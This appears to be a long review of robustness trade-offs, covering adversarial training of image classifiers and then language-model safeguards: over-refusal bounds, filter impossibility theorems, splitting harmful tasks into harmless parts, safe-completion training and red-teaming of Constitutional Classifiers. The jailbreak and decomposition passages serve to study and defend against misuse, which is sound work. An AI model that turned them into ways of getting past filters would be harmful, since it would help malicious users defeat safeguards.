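Larger networks also help, and they help more when trained on more images. Replacing a WideResNet-34-10 with a WideResNet-70-16 raised one 2022 method's robust accuracy by only 1.4 points when no images were added. A similar enlargement, from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16, added 3.1 points with additional real images and 3.5 points with a million generated ones.

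Most of the generated images come from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. These images help because adversarially trained networks tend to memorize their training images, as Yang and colleagues' networks did. Memorizing is much harder when the training set contains hundreds of millions of different images.

The quality of the generated images matters as much as their number. In 2021, increasing the number from 1 million to 100 million raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 by only about 2 points. The 2023 entry used half as many images from a better generator, and both its accuracies were more than 4 points higher, though other changes in training may have contributed.

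Generated images also show that part of what looked like a data limit was a method artifact. RobustBench doesn't count them as extra data, because the generators learn from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network entirely on generated images, and it reached 93.3% standard and 71.7% robust accuracy. Much of the information needed for that result must already have been in the 50,000 images, and earlier training methods failed to extract it. But the better method uses far more computation, because each adversarial training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, and the attack is now run on hundreds of millions of images.

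### What robustness still costs in standard accuracy

RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 94.8% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The 2017 defense's standard accuracy was almost 8 points lower than that network's, and the 2024 defense's was 1 point lower.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) argues that such comparisons understate the loss of accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. By that standard, the 2024 network is still almost 6 points behind. Bunzel also compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 points on this benchmark. That gap may also understate the loss, because many of the robust networks were trained on millions of images that were not used to train the ordinary ones.

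Robust classifiers lose more standard accuracy on harder datasets. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, compared with CIFAR-10's ten. The best robust classifier RobustBench lists for it has 75.2% standard and 42.7% robust accuracy, while Bunzel reports 96.1% standard accuracy for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, the ten most robust networks average 77.9% standard accuracy, 13 points below the best ordinary classifier. Of the three datasets, CIFAR-10 therefore best supports claims that the trade-off is disappearing.

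Combining networks can recover some of the loss. A 2024 method called MixedNUTS blends the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, and reaches 95.2% standard and 69.7% robust accuracy. Its robust network was trained on 50 million generated images, like the 2023 network in the table. Compared with that 2023 network, MixedNUTS has about 2 points higher standard accuracy and 1 point lower robust accuracy. It needs no further training, but it must run two large networks on every image.

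The top robust score has not changed since 2024. MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, appeared to raise it to 75.3%, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.1%. Bunzel still uses the higher figure. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. However, the leaderboard has no entries from 2025 or later, so the top score may have stalled partly because of a lack of submissions.

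Methods for smaller networks continue to improve. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy against the worst of several attacks by about 5 points, with a modest loss of standard accuracy. The evaluation did not use the AutoAttack battery, so the gain isn't directly comparable with RobustBench scores.

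### A scaling law that levels off near 90%

To find out how far larger networks and more images could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters. They used seven sources of generated images of varying quality and up to 100 million images per network. They then fitted several formulas to the results, including

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

L is the loss on test images, both unaltered and attacked. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as images are added. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. B and E both shrink as the generated images become more realistic.

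The fitted values of α and β are almost equal, so a developer with more computing power should enlarge the network and the training set at about the same rate. Earlier developers had made their networks too large for the number of images they trained on. The 2023 record holder had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters, which reached 71.6%. This gain came from using the same computation better, but their final result of 73.7% required more computation.

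The formula also accurately predicted the results for two image sources that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it. Extended far beyond the experiments, it predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human performance is also about 90%, and that reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best network. By their method of counting, 10³⁰ operations would be enough to train a language model like the 7-billion-parameter Llama about 25 million times, even though the CIFAR-10 task is only to sort thumbnails into ten classes.

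Better images could save a lot of that computation. For 10²⁵ operations, the formula predicts a loss of 0.61 with images from one of the best generators in the study and 0.53 with perfect images. It also predicts that the loss with that generator could never fall below 0.56, however large the network and the training set. A second formula gives a smaller difference between the minimum losses for the two kinds of images, but predicts a similar benefit from perfect images at 10²⁵ operations.

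The projected ceiling is much weaker evidence than the measurements. The formula assumes a fixed loss E, estimated from runs that used billions of times less computation than the projection covers. The formula also describes only one family of networks and one style of adversarial training. A new architecture or training method could follow a different curve, just as generated images put later networks on a better curve than those of 2017. The study therefore supports a computation limit for current methods but can't establish an existence limit.

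### Attacked images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling might come from the test itself. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can read images, classified the altered versions of those 2,629 images. The people got about 64% right and GPT-4 got 44%. The people did about 25 percentage points better on the unaltered versions.

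The team counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object. In one example, people no longer agreed that a picture of a horse showed a horse after the attack.

Assuming people would classify all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the scaling law's ceiling. This match is limited evidence because only three researchers were tested. Around a third of their mistakes would probably have happened without an attack, since they also misread some unaltered thumbnails. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and attacks designed to fool people might do so more often.

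The test nevertheless shows that a network with 100% robust accuracy would be wrong about some pictures. Every altered picture lies within the budget of its original, so the network would have to label an altered picture of a horse as a horse even where people clearly see another animal. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found this excessive invariance in MNIST digits, and here it appears at a budget that researchers had considered safe for CIFAR-10. Such a network may well exist, since Yang and colleagues came close to a perfect score by training on the test images themselves.

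The argument that human perception keeps classes apart also becomes weaker, because it rests on the assumption that no change within the budget alters the right answer. By this count, that assumption fails for about 7% of the test images.

However, invalid pictures explain only part of the network's errors. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.5%, while their estimate of human accuracy rose to 96.5%. The remaining 17-point gap is on pictures that people can still read.

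### Training one network against several attacks

Methods for resisting several perturbation types at once differ mainly in how they choose training attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's worst-case strategy trains on the most damaging of several separate attacks. Maini and colleagues combined all three norms into a single attack called multi steepest descent. At each step, it tries a small change to every pixel, a change along the gradient and a larger change to a few pixels. It brings each result back within its norm's size limit and continues from the one that raises the loss most.

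Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, found a cheaper approach that leaves out l-2 attacks. It relies on the fact that blending l-infinity and l-1 attacks gives an attacker no advantage against a linear classifier. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 and 12, the blends include every l-2 change of size up to 0.618. A linear classifier that resists both l-infinity and l-1 attacks therefore resists l-2 attacks at the usual budget of 0.5 without any l-2 training. Neural networks aren't linear, but Croce and Hein expected the same to hold approximately, and their measurements agreed. The method has four steps:

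1. Start with a network that already resists one type of attack.
2. For each batch of training images, choose either an l-infinity or an l-1 attack at random, in proportion to the network's recent error under each. If it currently fails on 90% of images under l-1 attacks and 50% under l-infinity attacks, choose l-1 with probability 0.9/1.4, or 64%.
3. Run ten steps of the chosen attack and adjust the weights so that the network does better on the altered images.
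4. Repeat for three passes through the CIFAR-10 training images.

Croce and Hein applied this method to the 2020 WideResNet-70-16 trained with additional real images. Its union robustness rose from 8.1% to 51.2%. Robust accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3% against l-1 attacks and from 66.9% to 78.2% against l-2 attacks, but fell from 65.6% to 54.3% against l-infinity attacks. On a small ResNet-18, the method and the worst-case strategy both reached 42.2% union robustness, but the method took 160 seconds per pass and the worst-case strategy took 466.

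*RAMP* addresses the quick loss of l-infinity robustness during fine-tuning against l-1 attacks. For each image, the method generates one attack of each type. If the network withstands the l-infinity attack, training pushes its output under the l-1 attack towards its output under the l-infinity attack. To preserve standard accuracy, the method also adds the parts of ordinary training's weight updates that point in roughly the same direction as the updates from robust training.

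The next table compares the best union robustness in these papers with the robustness of an l-infinity specialist, using the same network design and the usual budgets. All the union scores are from RAMP. In Croce and Hein's results for ResNet-18 and WideResNet-70-16, the l-infinity specialist scores lower than the l-1 and l-2 specialists, so its score is the highest union robustness a single network could reach without a trade-off.

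| Network | Additional real images | Specialist's robust accuracy | Union robustness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | no | 48.1 | 44.6 | 3.5 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 49.3 | 43.3 | 6.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2019) | yes | 59.5 | 52.7 | 6.8 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2020) | yes | 62.8 | 52.9 | 9.9 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | yes | 65.9 | 53.3 | 12.6 |

A ResNet-18 trained against a single type of attack reaches at most 22.1% union robustness. Training the same network on the same images against several attacks doubles that figure, by far the largest gain from method. Later refinements added little at these budgets. In their own tests, Maini and colleagues reported 47.0% for multi steepest descent and 40.6% for earlier approaches. But when Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 with each method and used newer attacks, multi steepest descent reached 43.9% and the older worst-case strategy 44.0%.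 RAMP reached 44.6%, but its lead is smaller than the variation between training runs.

Starting from larger networks trained on additional images raised union robustness by about 8 to 9 points over ResNet-18, but it improved specialists even more, so the gap grew. The gap may have grown because the comparison is unfair to the larger networks, which is a simpler explanation than a real conflict that appears only once networks are good enough. The ResNet-18 trained against several attacks from the start, while the other four were only briefly fine-tuned against them after long training against l-infinity attacks. For ResNet-18, fine-tuning with RAMP gives 42.9%, about 2 points less than full training. Croce and Hein also found that more passes steadily improve union robustness. Neither paper trained a WideResNet-70-16 against several attacks from scratch, so it is unknown how much of the 12.6-point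 gap would remain.

The size of the conflict also depends heavily on the budgets. With the l-infinity budget cut to 2/255 and the others unchanged, a ResNet-18 trained with RAMP reaches a union robustness of 59.1%. The weakest specialist is then the l-1 network, and Croce and Hein's l-1 specialist of the same design has 59.5% robust accuracy. The single RAMP network almost matches it and has slightly higher standard accuracy (86.3% compared with 85.9%). The figures come from separate papers, so the small difference means little, but they leave hardly any room for a trade-off. The training method also matters more at these budgets, since the worst-case strategy reaches only 56.4%.

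On ImageNet, the best union robustness in these papers is 29.1%, for an XCiT-S network. Croce and Hein's l-1 specialist of the same design reaches 33.9%, about 5 points higher. The loss of standard accuracy is larger, with RAMP's network classifying 66.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 72.8% for the l-infinity specialist it started from.

Newer methods still bring gains. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a network of several experts and sends each image to the ones that suit it. It raised union robustness on CIFAR-100 from 15.2% with multi steepest descent to 18.2%, and on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet from 35.8% to 39.7%. Standard accuracy and robustness to each norm also rose, so these are Pareto improvements. *S2O* (2026) reports that RAMP with an added penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights gave the best union robustness to date at two other combinations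 of budgets. These results support the view that immature methods are still part of the problem, although union robustness on CIFAR-100 remains low.

### Attacks that the network never saw in training

If robustness to different attacks always competed for the same limited capacity, training against more types should weaken a network against all the others. Croce and Hein tested this with eight attacks that none of their networks had trained on. These included changing a few pixels arbitrarily, covering a patch, adding fog or snow, and distorting the picture elastically. In each case the attacker searched for the most harmful version. The results below are for WideResNet-28-10, in percent:

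| Training | Standard accuracy | Average over the eight attacks | Worst of the eight for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| l-infinity attacks | 81.9 | 30.5 | 2.0 |
| l-2 attacks | 87.8 | 29.6 | 4.5 |
| l-1 attacks | 83.5 | 34.9 | 8.6 |
| Worst of all three | 80.1 | 39.7 | 15.3 |
| Croce and Hein's method | 79.1 | 40.4 | 15.9 |

The networks trained against several norms did best on average and nearly doubled the best specialist's score in the worst case. They lost only slightly more standard accuracy than the l-infinity specialist. Different kinds of robustness can therefore support each other. *RAMP* reports the same pattern on six attacks that Croce and Hein also used. Its method reached 26.1% in the worst case, compared with 24.4% for the worst-case strategy and 19.1% for the best specialist.

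The benefit doesn't extend to every kind of robustness. In Croce and Hein's tests against adversarial fog, their network classified 34.8% of images correctly, compared with 47.3% for an ordinary network. Adversarial robustness doesn't guarantee robustness to accidental damage, such as blur or sensor noise, either. On a standard collection of such corruptions, Croce and Hein's network scored 71.3%, about the same as the ordinary network's 71.6% and well below the l-2 specialist's 79.2%. One network in the *RAMP* comparison, designed specifically for accidental damage, classified 91.1% of corrupted images correctly but had no robustness against the worst of the six attacks. RAMP's network scored 75.5% on the corrupted images.

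## Whether harmful and harmless requests can be told apart

Nearly every photograph in an image benchmark has one right label, but a request to a language model may not have one right response. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people perceive refusals, pairs identical questions with an innocent and a malicious scenario. Someone who asks which documents prove a person's identity could be a notary preparing for a signing or a thief planning to impersonate somebody. A model that sees only the question has to treat the two alike, so it must either help the thief or fail the notary. The more often such cases occur, the less any model can reduce over-refusal and harmful compliance at the same time.

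### A lower bound on the two failures

Consider a rule that sees only the text of a request and either answers it fully or refuses. Assume that every answer to a harmful request counts as harmful compliance. Let P be the distribution of texts that harmless users send and Q the distribution of texts that harmful users send. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same set of texts:

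TV(P, Q) = maximum over sets S of |P(S) − Q(S)|.

It is 0 if both groups send the same texts equally often, and 1 if they never send the same text. The bound takes a few steps:

1. Let A be the set of texts that the rule answers. It then answers a share P(A) of harmless requests and a share Q(A) of harmful ones.
2. Its over-refusal rate is 1 − P(A), and its harmful compliance rate is Q(A).
3. The two rates add up to 1 − [P(A) − Q(A)].
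4. The difference in brackets can't exceed TV(P, Q), so the sum is at least 1 − TV(P, Q).
5. A rule that sometimes decides by coin toss is a mixture of fixed rules. Its sum is an average of theirs, so it can't be lower either.

A rule that answers exactly the texts that are more common among harmless users reaches the bound. Tramèr and Boneh's proof for images uses the same argument in the extreme case where the distance is zero and the two errors sum to 1. The argument doesn't involve training data or network size, so no rule of this kind can beat the bound, however it is trained. The bound depends only on how much the two groups' texts overlap.

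In an invented example, 80% of harmful requests use wording that no harmless request uses. The other 20% share their wording with 5% of harmless requests, and within this shared wording, both groups use the same phrases in the same proportions.

| | Harmful-only wording | Shared wording | Harmless-only wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Harmless requests | 0% | 5% | 95% |

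The largest gap is 95 points, because 95% of harmless requests and no harmful requests have harmless-only wording. The two failure rates therefore add up to at least 5%. A model that refuses all requests with shared wording reaches this minimum, with 5% over-refusal and no harmful compliance. A model that accepts them all has no over-refusal but 20% harmful compliance. Refusing half of them at random gives 2.5% over-refusal and 10% harmful compliance. All three results lie on the Pareto frontier, and training cannot improve on them while the model sees only the text.

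The lowest sum of error rates isn't always the best choice, because harmless requests are usually far more common. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, refusing every request with wording that both kinds share stops 20 harmful requests and turns away 4,995 harmless ones. That isn't worthwhile if the harm is a rude joke, but it may be if the harm is a weapon that could kill thousands.

The distance is hard to estimate for real requests because long messages seldom repeat word for word. Collections of harmful and harmless prompts would have almost no texts in common, so their measured distance would be close to 1 even if both were written in exactly the same way. Yang and colleagues' separation test for images has the same weakness.

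### Misreading a request that is clear

Much over-refusal is unrelated to this bound. When a shopkeeper in *OR-Bench* asks which shoplifting methods to watch for, the question states its innocent purpose, and a model that refuses has misread it.

Before a language model responds to a prompt, it converts the prompt into lists of numbers called an internal representation. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) examined where prompts fall in this representation and selected those near the border between the benign and harmful regions. The selected prompts weren't toxic but closely resembled harmful ones. Their wording still differs from that of harmful prompts, so a better model could place the two further apart.

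A model's representation of a text can lose information but can't add any, so the total variation distance between harmful and harmless requests can't be larger in the representation than in the texts. Over-refusal caused by this lost information is a method artifact or a result of too little data or computation. Only overlap between the texts of harmful and harmless requests creates an existence limit.

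### How context shrinks the overlap

The bound also depends on the information the model has about the user. Context such as earlier messages, the type of service or a verified profession can increase the total variation distance but cannot reduce it, because a rule can always ignore the extra information.

Suppose the developer in the example can verify professional credentials. Of the harmless users whose requests have the shared wording, 80% have verified credentials, compared with 5% of the harmful ones. The model answers requests with that wording only from verified users. Its over-refusal rate is 20% of 5%, or 1%, and its harmful compliance rate is 5% of 20%, also 1%. The sum of the two rates falls from 5% to 2%, which is the new lower bound.

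Verification matters because anyone can claim a profession. If harmful users do so as often as harmless users, the claim doesn't help tell the two groups apart, and the bound returns to 5%.

Harmful users can also change their wording in response to a safeguard. If they all adopted the shared wording, accepting it would raise harmful compliance from 20% to 100%, while refusing it would still produce only 5% over-refusal. Copying the other 95% of harmless requests, such as those for cake recipes, wouldn't get them answers they could use. The minimum over-refusal rate needed to stop every harmful user is therefore the share of harmless requests whose answers could be used to cause harm.

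### Filters that compute less than the model

Harmful and harmless requests might differ in ways that take too much computation to detect. Many developers place a filter in front of a model to block harmful prompts, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, investigated whether an efficient filter can always do this. They assume the following:

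- The filter's designers can send prompts to the model and see its outputs, but they can't inspect its weights.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. A filter with as much computing power could replace the model, and somebody would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.
- The filter accepts ordinary innocent prompts with high probability, which excludes the trivial filter that blocks everything.
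- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are a cryptographic tool for creating a message quickly that nobody can read without a set amount of computation.

Under these assumptions, Ball and colleagues proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. A filter that accepts 99% of the innocent prompts will therefore accept about 99% of the harmful ones. The limit is computational, because a fast filter cannot separate the two sources even when they are far apart in total variation distance. Bubeck and colleagues showed a similar limit with an image task in which efficient learners cannot find the robust pattern.

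They extended the result to filters with any feasible amount of computation, but these versions require a model that cooperates with malicious users through a secret or public key. A further theorem covers filters that check the model's answers. For every model, there is another of similar speed that gives harmful answers, and no efficient filter can distinguish these from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. An output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognize in an answer, so this theorem matters only where harm is hard to recognize. One example in the paper is a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer.

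The proofs establish that some models defeat every efficient filter. Ball and colleagues concede that the behavior of the model they construct is contrived, but argue that flaws which once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million in 2016 from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The example is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often a filter would fail on the prompts people actually send.

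Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe, so judgment has to be built into the model itself. They object to a 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues to guard powerful systems with a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world but pursue no goals of its own. A guard weaker than the system it guards would miss some harmful prompts, they argue, while an equally capable one would leave little reason to use the untrusted system at all.

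The theorem on prompts limits where developers can put a safeguard, but it doesn't imply that the model itself must refuse harmless requests. A model with enough computation to understand a harmful prompt could also recognize that it is harmful and decline.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Sometimes the harm lies in a combination of answers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that a harmful task can be split into harmless parts, which a user can request in separate conversations. Each request then looks harmless to a safeguard that judges one conversation at a time. Refusing any of them counts as over-refusal, while answering them all contributes to harm without any recorded harmful compliance. The total variation bound doesn't cover this failure because it assumes that each request is either harmful or harmless by itself.

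A developer could still block such a task by withholding any one essential part. Withholding the part that the fewest legitimate users want causes the least over-refusal, but still a lot if every part is common knowledge in programming or chemistry.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that the argument assumes a user who knows which parts to ask for and how to combine them, and someone who knows that much may learn little from the model. In the extreme case, a user could assemble any dangerous document from single letters of the alphabet, but a model that supplies the letters reveals nothing. They conclude that developers have to assess the practical risk case by case.

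Glukhov and colleagues also draw on Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Since language models read and write programs, no filter can correctly judge every program by what it does. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite virus detection as a sign that the problem is hard in practice. Virus scanners are still useful, though, and a theorem about every possible program provides little information about error rates on typical ones.

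Another of their theorems concerns filters that see only the model's output and must judge it by what the reader can learn from it. If the filter has no information about what the reader already knows, it can't be consistent unless it permits everything or nothing. The proof requires a model that follows complicated instructions without error, and they note that existing models often make mistakes.

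Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter can guarantee safety without severely restricting what the model can do. They recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, with monitoring of users and access controls that separate trusted users and sources from untrusted ones. In terms of the bound, these measures add context that a malicious user can't easily copy. The theorems also don't cover methods that read the model's internal representations, although Glukhov and colleagues doubt that such methods could offer guarantees.

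### Grading the answer instead of the request

The total variation bound assumes that a model either answers in full or refuses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method that removes this restriction. The method, which OpenAI used for its GPT-5 models, targets dual-use requests, where the same information can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a question about igniting fireworks. The user might be planning a July 4th display, doing a school project or building explosives.

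OpenAI's o3, which preceded GPT-5, had learned to comply or refuse based on the intent it inferred. It fully answered a technical question about fireworks but refused a request for the same information in different words. GPT-5 withheld the specific figures, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a template for the calculation without numbers.

Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, developers give a model a written content policy with each request, record its reasoning and answer, and then train it to reproduce both without the policy. The model learns to choose among a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

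The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training favors those with a higher reward. Two other models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The reward is their product:

r = h × s.

A serious violation of the policy has s = 0, and a borderline one has a value in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful and safe alternatives. With invented scores, four possible answers to a dual-use request might compare as follows:

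| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Some of the detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The reward multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, so a response with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal also gets little reward, whereas refusal training rewards it fully whenever refusing is correct.

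### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. Both versions had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those two models differ in many other ways.

Human reviewers compared pairs of answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior, with three to five reviewers for each pair. They didn't know which model had written which answer, and they judged safety by their own standards instead of OpenAI's policy.

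| Reviewers' judgment | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled comparison, safe completions also reduced the number of clearly unsafe answers by a third. This was a Pareto improvement on the reviewers' two measures with the same architecture and amount of safety training, so at least part of the trade-off under refusal training came from the method.

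Yuan and colleagues also had a model grade answers to about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects, this time against OpenAI's policies. In the controlled comparison, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illicit acts, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild, because the method made unsafe answers less severe overall. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, and safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

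The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on the same scale, came on malicious prompts. This gain is weak evidence about over-refusal, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety education 2 and concrete alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point or two by refusing more informatively. On benign prompts, where over-refusal occurs, the gain was small but statistically significant.

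The automatic helpfulness scores also exclude unsafe answers. If a refusal-trained model answers half of its dual-use prompts in dangerous detail and refuses the other half, only the refusals count towards its score. The human comparisons avoid this problem because reviewers judged helpfulness on every pair.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behavior. The old policy required a refusal when a prompt asked for instructions on wrongdoing or closely resembled such a request. Under the new one, an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, is now acceptable. Some of the difference between o3 and GPT-5 may therefore come from a change in what counts as safe. The reviewers' ratings didn't depend on either policy, which makes them useful evidence, although OpenAI designed and ran the whole evaluation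 of its own method.

### When a legitimate user needs the dangerous detail

Safe completions change the range of possible answers, but they don't make harmful and harmless users easier to tell apart. Two people who send the same words still get the same kind of answer. But a different range of answers can reduce the combined harm from misuse and unnecessary refusals when an answer helps legitimate users much more than malicious ones.

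In the earlier example, suppose general guidance gives a legitimate user 80% of the benefit of a full answer but gives a malicious user only 10% of the help. If the model gives this guidance whenever a request uses shared wording, the lost benefit is 20% of 5%, or 1%, and the harmful help is 10% of 20%, or 2%. The total of 3% is below the 5% minimum for a model that can only answer or refuse.

The advantage disappears when the dangerous detail is exactly what the legitimate user needs, because every piece of information then helps both users equally. If an answer contains a share b of the useful detail, the total loss is 5% × (1 − b) + 20% × b, or 5% + 15% × b. The total is lowest, again at 5%, when the model withholds everything. In this example, a partial answer is better than a refusal only if the share of harmful help it gives is less than a quarter of the share of legitimate benefit.

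*Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help people get around unjust rules, uses a test that identifies many of these hard cases. Under this test, knowledge is dual-use if somebody could take it from a helpful answer and cause harm with it in a completely different context. A method for defeating a common type of lock is therefore dual-use, whether a locksmith or a burglar asks for it. Advice that works only in the user's own situation is not dual-use, so a model can often give it in full.

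Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proved a more general version of the conflict: any mechanism that caps how much dangerous information a model reveals also caps its usefulness to legitimate users who need the same knowledge. The cap on usefulness is loose when the dangerous knowledge differs from what legitimate users need, and safe completions work best in those cases.

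Better refusals can't solve this problem either. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. This helps a user who can reach the same goal another way, but a fireworks technician who needs a particular figure still doesn't get it from the model.

Context about the user still helps in these cases. Using the verified credentials from the earlier example, the model can give full detail to verified users and refuse everyone else. This lowers the total loss from 5% to 2%, even when both groups want the same information.

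## Whether a safeguard can reduce both jailbreaks and needless refusals

A better safeguard could reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal wherever harmful and harmless requests differ in wording or context. To show that a particular safeguard does this, researchers need a comparison that isolates its effect, such as OpenAI's controlled test of safe completions. The most detailed record for a safeguard that runs alongside a model comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

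### Judging an answer together with its prompt

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers monitor conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The original classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned, or trained further, for this task. Anthropic generates the training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. For example, Claude may help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents.

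Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced the system in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and needless refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

The original system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and the answer classifier couldn't see the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this separation left gaps, because some answers look harmless without the prompt. Jailbreaks that used these gaps often made the answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between the two worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that do less damage.

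A single exchange classifier replaced the pair. It checks the prompt, then continuously checks the answer in the context of the prompt as Claude writes it, so it can stop an answer midway.

To compare the two designs, Cunningham and colleagues set each one to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. They then offered rewards to red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the eight questions, it produced an answer that scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's.

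Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design (0.01871 per thousand) and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (0.00885 per thousand). Four attacks on the old design worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. The refusal rate on Anthropic's real traffic also fell, from 0.073% to 0.038%.

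Both failures became rarer, but the computation required rose by half because a larger model had to read the answers. The evidence for fewer vulnerabilities is also weaker than the rates suggest. If the two designs were equally vulnerable and every query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

### A cheap screen before the expensive check

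Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation required with a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger classifier. The system refuses only if the larger classifier also flags the exchange. The small classifier can therefore raise many false alarms without causing refusals, but it has to catch nearly every jailbreak, because the larger one checks only flagged exchanges.

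The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one. It runs on every exchange, and the large one runs on a tenth of them, so the average compute per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 times what running the large classifier on everything would take. The actual system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient large classifier. Most of the saving therefore came from better engineering of the classifier, and the rest came from the cascade.

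In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. The probe turns a weighted sum of Claude's activations, the numbers that represent the text inside the model, into a probability of harm. Claude computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

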